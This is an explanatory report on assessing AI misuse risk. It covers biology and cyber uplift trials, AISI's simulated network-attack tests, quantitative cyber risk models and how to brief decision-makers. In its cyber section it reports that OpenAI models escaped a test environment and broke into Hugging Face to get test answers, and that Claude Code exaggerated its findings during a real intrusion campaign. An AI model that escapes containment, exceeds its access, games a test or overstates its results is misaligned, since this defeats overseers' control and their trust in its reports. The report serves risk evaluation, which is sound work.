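If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the four numbers, which is 1.8% without a model. Model A makes the knowledge and planning steps certain to succeed, which multiplies the chance of completing the attack by 1.4. Model B helps only with the laboratory work, which still fails 85% of the time, but it triples the chance of completing the attack.

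A scorecard could easily rank the wrong model as more dangerous. Averaged over the four steps, Model A raises the success rate by 7.5 percentage points and Model B by only 2.5. Model A would also look more impressive on benchmarks, because written tests measure knowledge and planning best. But no model could beat Model A's 1.4-fold improvement by helping more with those two steps, since they already succeed every time with Model A's help. The success rate of the laboratory step could still rise twentyfold.

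The product is correct only if each number is the chance of success for people who have already completed the earlier steps. Testers usually measure each step separately, and people who are good at one may be good at others. In the extreme case, where everyone who can do the laboratory work can also do everything else, the chance of completing the attack is 5%, almost three times the original estimate. Model A would make no difference to these people, while Model B would still triple their number. The true figure would instead be below 1.8% if people with laboratory skills were more likely than others to be noticed and stopped.

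Ten independent tries at the laboratory work would raise the chance of completing the attack to about 14%, so a model could make a large difference just by speeding up each try. But tries by the same person are rarely independent, since someone who lacks a skill may fail every time for the same reason.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Models were outperforming experts on biology benchmarks by early 2025. For example, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Such benchmarks, which SecureBio's dashboard also tracks, measure the model alone.

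Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use that ability. Participants worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. However, only ten people answered most of the written questions, so the result depends a good deal on who those ten were.

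Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On SecureBio's virology test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Part of that gap may come from comparing newer models with older ones, but the novices were clearly not getting the most out of the models they had. For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that every uplift study test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. With all three, researchers can tell a weak model from a good model that people use badly.

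None of these people had to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that represent stages in making a virus from a genetic sequence. About half could use the internet, and the rest could use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which group they were in.

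| Outcome | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The core sequence was the main outcome, and the percentages represent only four successes in the model group and five in the comparison group. The ratio of the model group's success rate to the comparison group's is 0.79, which taken literally means that models made novices worse. One more success in the model group would have raised it to 0.99.

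Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but a slight disadvantage or a more than twofold benefit would also fit the data. The estimate is a prediction for a single new task, and it would be a mistake to compound it across several. Doing so for the three core tasks would give an uplift of about 2.9, but the direct estimate for the whole sequence was 1.32.

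The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one, so a summary that turned "no significant difference" into "no uplift" would be wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing uplift studies around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and use fivefold uplift as their example. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of that size with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The interval for the core sequence, from 0.24 to 2.62, excludes fivefold uplift. But the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because far fewer people finished than expected. Experts and professional forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

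Participants with models also got further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher among participants with models than among those without. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, but they do suggest that models helped people get started.

Zhang's novices and Hong's used models of much the same generation, so newer models can't explain why uplift was so much greater for on-screen tasks. The studies used different measures, accuracy in one and the chance of completing a task in the other, but the contrast still supports the view in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work.

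### What the trial means for newer models

A common explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, and *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports another cause. The table follows the model group through one of the core tasks, assembling pieces of DNA.

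| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the model group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Many of the 60 people requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Choosing the pieces is purely computational, and the models often gave bad advice about it. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, and since only 12 succeeded, the hands-on work had looked like the main obstacle.

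If better advice had got all 60 people to the hands-on stage, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled with their hands. Still, it shows how much of an apparently physical bottleneck a better model could remove. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

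As of late November 2026, there seemed to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so nobody has tested that prediction. Some SecureBio scientists think that people put too much trust in inexperience as a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

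The trial's conditions were also easier than those of real misuse in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real misuser, didn't have to obtain materials, but they could work only during study hours and had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the trial covered only novices. METR, where one of the investigators works, expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run.

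New models come out faster than anyone can run such trials, and four came out during this one. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check what benchmark scores mean. Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that a new model would need a human trial only if the predicted uplift was worrying. That could work once there are many trials to fit the formula to, but one large laboratory trial is not enough. For now, an accurate entry for a 2026 model would read: "Mid-2025 models gave novices modest uplift. Uplift from this model has not been tested in a laboratory but is probably higher."

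### A simulated attack without defenders

Physical work is much less of an obstacle in cyber, so testers can have a model attempt a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

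The 6 successes in 10 attempts reported in the first section came from a later version of Mythos Preview. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, that version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% interval is roughly 11% to 60% for 3 successes and 31% to 83% for 6, so the improvement on The Last Ones, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

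A small change in how reliably a model completes each step can greatly change how often it finishes a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need a 96.3% success rate on each step to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%. A test of individual steps would barely show that difference. In practice, models tend to get stuck at particular points. The earlier version's seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps each, and an attacker with some skill might have continued from where the model stopped.

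The range makes the attack easier in other ways. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each of the 32 steps, an attack that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time would succeed about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.95³²). AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The Decoder reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

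But the range may also understate what models can do, because AISI capped the computing budget and the model was still improving when it reached the cap. Some evidence also comes from real networks. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get answers to the test they were taking. One incident can't give a success rate, but it shows that a model can break into a working company's systems.

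### A real campaign with people in charge

Cyber ranges test models working alone, but most misusers would work alongside the model. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them.

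Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each intrusion. They also had to check the AI's claims, because it sometimes exaggerated what it had found or reported login details that didn't work.

The campaign took place in September 2025, about seven months before AISI reported the first model to finish The Last Ones. A skilled group broke into real organisations with a model that probably couldn't have completed the simulated attack alone. The people supplied the judgement the model lacked, so a release committee that took a failure on the range as proof of safety would have been wrong about this group.

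The case is strong evidence that capable actors find models worth using, but it can't show how much the model helped, because there was no comparison group. A state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, perhaps more slowly or with more staff. The account also comes from Anthropic's own investigation.

### One model, several verdicts

Anthropic's assessment of a model it released in June 2026 shows how much the verdict depends on the actor. The model comes in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both forms uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

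| Actor | Harm | Anthropic's judgement of the model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a basic technical background | A known weapon | Treated as having this capability (CB-1) |
| A well-resourced group | Not specified in the card's summary | Can significantly help |
| A group without rare expert talent | A novel weapon | Threshold not crossed (CB-2), but much less clearly than for earlier models |

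The last two judgements can both be true. A well-funded laboratory with good scientists may work much faster with the model and still lack the exceptional expert it would need to design something new. In its assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic identifies that rare talent as the limiting factor for novel weapons and judges that the model can't replace it. Such a laboratory already has most of what it needs, so its chance of success depends mainly on designing the weapon. Anthropic's doubt about CB-2 therefore matters more than its confidence about the easier steps.

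Whether a model reaches the threshold also depends on the threshold's exact wording. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's earlier assessment of Mythos Preview, a model reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. A model that "can significantly uplift" well-resourced actors comes close to that description, but its help would also have to extend to weapons of that kind. "Replacing rare expert talent" sounds like a stricter test, so anyone comparing the assessments needs to know which wording Anthropic applied.

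The novice verdict is less certain than it looks in the table. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make such weapons, so treating the model as CB-1 seems to be partly a precaution.

The effect of safeguards also depends on the actor. Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A filter that stops a novice who asks openly might do little against a professional who knows how legitimate scientists phrase their questions.

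### From test results to a verdict

The person writing the summary can reach a verdict by answering six questions in order. The table applies them to the invented ransomware row from the section "Choosing what to test and recording each result".

| Question | Answer for the ransomware row |
|---|---|
| Who is the actor, and what do they already have? | Five people who can prompt a model and know basic computing, with $20,000 and three months |
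| Which steps lead to the harm? | Get into one computer, take over the network, keep the hospitals' systems down for more than a week, and avoid being stopped |
| Which step is the bottleneck? | Taking over the network, according to experts |
| What is the evidence at that step? | 30% success (18% to 42%) with no defenders. The previous model managed 12%. Nobody tested such a group without a model |
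| What is the verdict? | The model can sometimes take over a network that nobody is defending. The tests don't establish whether this group could shut down a hospital network |
| How confident is the writer, and what would change the verdict? | Fairly confident about undefended networks, not at all about defended ones. A test with active defenders or a trial with novices could change it |

It helps to list the steps before looking at any test results, because otherwise the list tends to contain only steps that somebody has tested. Here, the developer tested one of the four steps. The original row also lacks the baseline needed to answer the fourth question. It compares the model with professional security testers and an earlier model, but not with five amateurs using search engines, so readers can't work out the uplift for this group from it.

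The bottleneck also depends on the actor. Professional criminals may already know how to take over a network, and a model might help them most by letting them attack 50 hospitals at once. For them, the 30% would be nearly irrelevant, and the relevant evidence would be how much human attention each attack needs. The questions therefore need new answers for each actor, and also for each new model, because a model that removes one bottleneck makes another step the hardest.

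The writer should state the verdict on what a group could do with the model separately from the confidence in that verdict. A verdict of "probably can't" may be enough for a release if confidence is high, but it calls for another test if confidence is low. Neither the verdict nor the confidence is a probability of harm, which also depends on how many such groups exist and how often they try. The section "Estimating harm with numerical risk models" describes how experts estimate those numbers.

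## Estimating harm with numerical risk models

Estimating how much harm to expect in a year takes more than a verdict that a group "probably can't" shut down a hospital network. The estimate has to combine an AI model's test results with figures for how many such groups exist, how often they attack and how much damage they do. Researchers led by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, have tried this for cyberattacks, first with one step of one attack and then with nine whole attacks.

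### The Cybench pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would succeed in making and deploying malware. The estimate uses Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, as a rough measure of difficulty.

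They picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of 25% without AI and assumed that the group could get past any safeguards. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

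These figures come from very few people. Eleven of the 20 experts invited agreed to take part, but two couldn't attend and two left halfway. Seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues removed the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. By the third puzzle, the published answers come from only five people.

The experts worked in two groups. For the second puzzle, everyone in Group A gave a final answer between 35% and 45%, while everyone in Group B said 27% or 28%. Group A thought many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development is much messier than a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. People in each group had heard one another's reasons, so the seven answers are closer to two independent opinions than to seven.

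Murray and colleagues list several faults in their method. The experts had only 15 minutes per puzzle, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The scenario didn't specify how good the company's defences were or how long the criminals had, and the question didn't specify whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. A clearer scenario would fix some of this, but not the disagreement over what puzzles show about real attacks. To address that disagreement, Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials, and say that more puzzles won't help.

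### Nine attacks, step by step

The larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), presents nine risk models. Each is a set of linked estimates leading from an AI model's abilities to the yearly cost of one kind of attack.

They first chose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a method, and the attackers cover five levels of operational capacity (OC).

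| Level | Typical attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud through phishing |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft for extortion; stealing and selling login details |
| OC3 | About ten people with up to $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large ones |
| OC4 | A leading cyber-capable institution | Disrupting a smaller electricity utility; disrupting a large one |
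| OC5 | One of the most capable states | Espionage |

Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were already common and left out any for which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. The nine attacks are therefore not a representative sample, and the share in which AI helps will tend to be higher than it is among cyberattacks in general.

Next they estimated the harm without AI, using figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press. "Without AI" here includes AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark task in the study. A cybersecurity expert checked each set of figures.

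To estimate an attack's chance of success, they divided it into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between computers. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Each stage has a probability of success given that the attacker has completed the one before, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, as in the four-step example in the previous section. If either of two independent techniques is enough to complete a stage, and their probabilities of success are *A* and *B*, the stage's chance of success is *A* + *B* − *AB*.

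They then tied each estimate to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws. Experts estimated each number several times, each time for an AI model that could solve harder tasks. The study reports results for two levels of ability. One is the best performance in October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other is saturation, at which a model can solve the hardest tasks in the study.

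Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached, supplied the estimates for ransomware against small companies. For each number, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed the results and revised their estimates. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates per round, covering ten numbers at five levels of difficulty, which took weeks. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

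The last step combines everything in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of losses. Taking all the values from the same expert makes sense because someone who is pessimistic about one number may be pessimistic about the others too. If the computer mixed experts, their errors would partly cancel, and the range of losses would look too narrow.

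### The formula, with an invented case

The study calculates expected harm from four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Suppose that 200 criminal groups attack small companies. Each attack has four stages, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so 5% of attacks succeed. AI raises the chance of success at the second stage from 0.4 to 0.64, which raises the overall chance to 8%. It also increases the other three factors.

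| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 240 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 37% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 | 100% |

The expected harm more than triples, even though none of the four factors doubles. A test of the second stage alone would have shown a 1.6-fold increase. The last column splits the increase among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each multiplier, as the study does, so defenders can see where AI is making the most difference.

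Errors multiply too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each figure in the "with AI" column is between half and double its true value. If the four errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is roughly $18 million to $288 million. The range is wider if the errors all go in the same direction.

The $72 million is the expected harm if every group has full use of the AI model. Murray and colleagues also assume full access, because attackers can still get past most safeguards, and suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. That factor should apply only to the $52 million increase due to AI. If a quarter of the groups get access, the expected harm is $20 million plus a quarter of $52 million, or $33 million. Multiplying the whole $72 million by a quarter would give $18 million, which is too low because safeguards on AI models don't prevent attacks made without AI.

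### What the study found

AI available in October 2025 raised the expected harm above the level without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates at saturation were considerably higher still. Leading models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the saturation estimates are probably more relevant to models in late 2026.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated harm fell. Claude's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that Claude often gave narrow, symmetrical ranges where the original figures had allowed for rare, very expensive attacks. For example, if 99% of attacks cost $100,000 and 1% cost $20 million, the average is $299,000. An estimator who puts the cost with AI at about $150,000, with a narrow range, cuts that average by about half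 even though the typical cost has risen. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes any attacker less effective.

The biggest rise at 2025 levels of ability was for invoice fraud by amateurs, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. This finding is plausible but has little to do with the benchmarks, neither of which tests deception. Claude's estimates of how good a model would be at fooling people were guesses based on how well it solves hacking tasks.

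Otherwise, AI didn't consistently help amateurs more than professionals overall, or the reverse. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increase across the scenarios, and attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. There was also no clear sign that AI leads ransomware groups to switch from targeting small companies to targeting large ones.

Uncertainty grew with the ability of the AI model in almost every scenario. All four factors contributed to it about equally, so better data on any one of them would not narrow the range much. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can help with comparisons, such as comparing defences to see which to improve first.

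### People and language models as estimators

Ransomware against small companies is the only scenario that both human experts and Claude estimated. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times Claude's.

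The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, though nobody knows whether the experts or Claude were nearer the truth. One expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because they had overlooked the figure without AI. Claude sometimes made a similar error, giving a lower estimate for an AI model that could solve more tasks. Experts whose answers were far from everyone else's should ideally have given wider ranges, but they didn't always do so.

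Claude's five invented experts also agreed with each other more than the real ones did. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which studied a different question, suggests that this is common. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for language models and from 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers. Language models learn from much the same text, so their agreement is a poor guide to how certain an estimate is.

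In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models as estimators in more detail. Fritz also worked on the December study, so this is not a fully independent check. Panels of simulated experts predicted how well an AI agent would do on a cyber benchmark, given the other agents' results. For the two leading models that played the experts, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the accuracy disappeared, which suggests that the panels were using what they knew about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

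Those correlations concern benchmark scores, which are much easier to predict than harm. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. The saturated estimates in the December study depend on the same kind of prediction. The panels' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat the malware pilot and a human panel's ransomware estimates, and the models' estimates agreed with the human ones on most quantities. The researchers traced one persistent gap in the ransomware estimates to an ambiguous question, and rewording it closed the gap. Doing this with a human panel would have taken months. But agreement with experts shows only that the models can imitate them, and the experts may be wrong.

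As of late November 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of the nine risk models' estimates with recorded losses. Such a comparison would be hard to make because ransomware losses vary a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and investigators often can't tell whether attackers used AI.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

The best argument for putting numbers on harm is that people can then see where they disagree. In the pilot, the two groups could have agreed that a model gave "some" help to criminals and never discovered that they meant very different amounts. Numerical predictions are also much easier to falsify than predictions that use words like "significantly", according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper to the December study.

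Decision-makers can also compare a numerical estimate with a tolerance for harm, the amount that a regulator or company has decided to accept. If the tolerance in the invented case were $50 million a year, the estimate of $72 million would exceed it. But given the range of $18 million to $288 million, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true figure is below $50 million. A decision-maker should see that probability as well as the estimate. A company also needs a numerical estimate of harm to say how much its safeguards reduce that harm.

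Critics can reply that there is too little data for these estimates. Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet, so even the estimates of harm without AI are partly guesses. The nuclear industry, which supporters like to cite, had an easier task. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas general-purpose AI has open-ended uses. They find no consensus on good practice, although the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to use "state of the art" methods. Murray co-wrote the paper, so these concerns are not limited to sceptics.

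Murray and colleagues accept most of these points about their own study. They reply that experts in other industries also have to fill gaps in data, and that published estimates give others something specific to correct. They add that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their methods. This is a good reason to continue the research, but not to rely on its first results.

False precision is a more practical worry, because someone copying a figure such as $72 million into a briefing can easily leave out its range. An average can also hide extreme losses, which matter most. A certain loss of $20 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 billion have the same expected value, but a government would prepare for them very differently. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately but have not yet done so. They also leave out new defences, because they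 think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

Benchmarks also become outdated. The study partly allows for this by including estimates for abilities that no AI model had yet reached, so a new model's scores can be matched to an existing estimate. This stops working once models can solve the hardest task, because every later model then gets the same estimate, however much better it is.

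Risk estimates can also use broad ranges instead of precise figures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another companion paper, accepts that precise figures are not always feasible or appropriate, and describes the UK's National Risk Register, which places each risk in a band for likelihood and a band for impact. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a formula similar to the one above, multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by how common the situation is and how severe the harm would be. The stated aim is to find the right order of magnitude. For the invented case, "tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year" would be a fair summary, and few decisions could safely depend on a more exact figure.

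### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Part of the difficulty is that experts have to guess how a benchmark score affects people's chance of success. The formula that Vaccaro and colleagues propose would replace that guess with a regression, an equation fitted to the results of past uplift trials:

uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Uplift here is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, and each *β* is a weight estimated from the trials. The benchmarks would vary by harm. They might test graduate-level knowledge and instruction-following for biology, and general coding and exploiting software flaws for cyber.

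Suppose that past trials gave weights of 0.02 for a biology test and 0.01 for an instruction-following test. A model that scores 70 and 80 on these tests has a predicted uplift of 2.2, and its successor, which scores 85 and 90, has a predicted uplift of 2.6. If the policy requires a human trial when predicted uplift is above 2.5, only the successor needs one.

Vaccaro and colleagues haven't fitted such an equation, and their table of published studies shows why it would be difficult. Only five of the nine entries give an uplift ratio, and these range from 0.94 to 2.5. The studies also used different tasks. Claude Opus 4 has a ratio of 2.5 for one biology task and 1.82 for another. Its benchmark scores were the same both times, so no single equation based on benchmarks could predict both ratios. Each task would need its own equation, fitted to even fewer results.

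Saturation would also limit the predictions of a risk model. In the invented equation, a model with full marks on both tests has a predicted uplift of 3, so the equation could never predict the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of a safety concern. The laboratory trial of novices is another reason for caution, because models that beat experts on written tests gave people much less help with physical work.

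Vaccaro and colleagues would also run some human trials as spot checks. These should include models with a low predicted uplift. If testers ran trials only on models the equation flagged, they would find its false alarms but not the dangerous models it missed.

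## Laying out the summary for decision-makers

A committee may spend ten minutes on evidence that took testers two months to produce. Its members will probably read the first page, glance at any table or chart, and ask a few questions. The first page should therefore contain everything that could change the decision and very little else.

### What goes on the first page

| Item | What to write | Mistake it helps to prevent |
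|---|---|---|
| Decision required | The options, who decides and by when | Reading the page as background information |
| Verdict for each threat | The actor, the harm, and whether the model has reached the threshold, hasn't, or might have | Letting a good result for one threat hide a bad one for another |
| Confidence | High, medium or low, with the main reason | Taking a guess for a finding |
| Strongest evidence on each side | One result that suggests danger and one that suggests safety | Seeing only the evidence that supports the verdict |
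| Untested areas | Threats, users or conditions that no test covered | Taking silence as good news |
| Model version and test date | The exact version for each verdict | Applying an old result to a new model |
| Safeguards assumed | Which safeguards were on during the tests, and which ones the verdict relies on | Confusing a refusal with an inability |
| Dissent | How many assessors disagreed, and why | Assuming that everyone agreed |
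| What would change the verdict | A test result or event that would reopen the question | Relying on the page after it has gone out of date |

The decision comes first because it determines which evidence matters. How often the standard version of a model refuses harmful requests matters a lot when deciding whether to release it as a chatbot, but hardly matters when deciding whether customers may fine-tune it.

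Writers tend to choose opposing evidence that is easy to dismiss. One remedy is to let an assessor who disagrees with the verdict choose the evidence. The dissent entry also needs to give the reason for the disagreement, because the committee can't tell from "four of five assessors agreed" whether the fifth had found a serious fault in a test or preferred to be cautious.

A page has room for about four threats in this much detail. If there are more, the writer can list a verdict for each and give the evidence only for those that could affect the decision.

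### Annexes and versions for different readers

The annexes should contain the full record of each test, reported to a standard such as STREAM, along with the threat models, the safeguard tests, the weights used in any index and the dissenters' own statements. They should also list what has changed since the last edition. A finding that could reverse the decision belongs on the first page, even if it is technical, because few committee members will open an annex.

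| Reader | What to add | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The consequences of each option, including delay; who is responsible for each safeguard | Most of the testing method |
| Regulator | All the annexes, including test tasks, raw results and any tests that the company abandoned | The business case |
| Public | Plain definitions; a note of what the company withheld and who outside the company has seen it | Details that would help a misuser |

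The verdicts, confidence and dates should be identical in all three versions. If the regulator reads "cannot rule out" and the public reads "safe to release", one of them has been misled. Preparing the three versions from a single file is safest, because any correction then appears in all of them.

Some laws set a minimum for the public version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), statutes in California, New York and Illinois, not all of them in force yet, require large developers to publish summaries when they deploy a new frontier model. The summaries must cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under its safety framework. They don't have to cover dissent or untested areas, so a developer who does only what is required could leave out both.

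### Risk matrices

Boards often like to see threats on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, usually shown by a colour. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed such grids mathematically and found that they can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%.

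Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu explain a simple example of Cox's in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), a risk matrix with two levels on each scale. A hazard is low risk if it is low on both scales, high risk if it is high on both, and medium risk otherwise. The invented threats below follow the same pattern. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high.

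| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| Moderate on both | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| Rare and severe | 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

The threat with the lowest rating has four times the expected harm of the other two. A board that worked down from the highest rating would deal with it last. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because choosing at random would do better.

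The problem arises when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this to be common, because people already work hard to prevent the worst outcomes. It is probably true of AI misuse too, since fraud is common and biological attacks are very rare.

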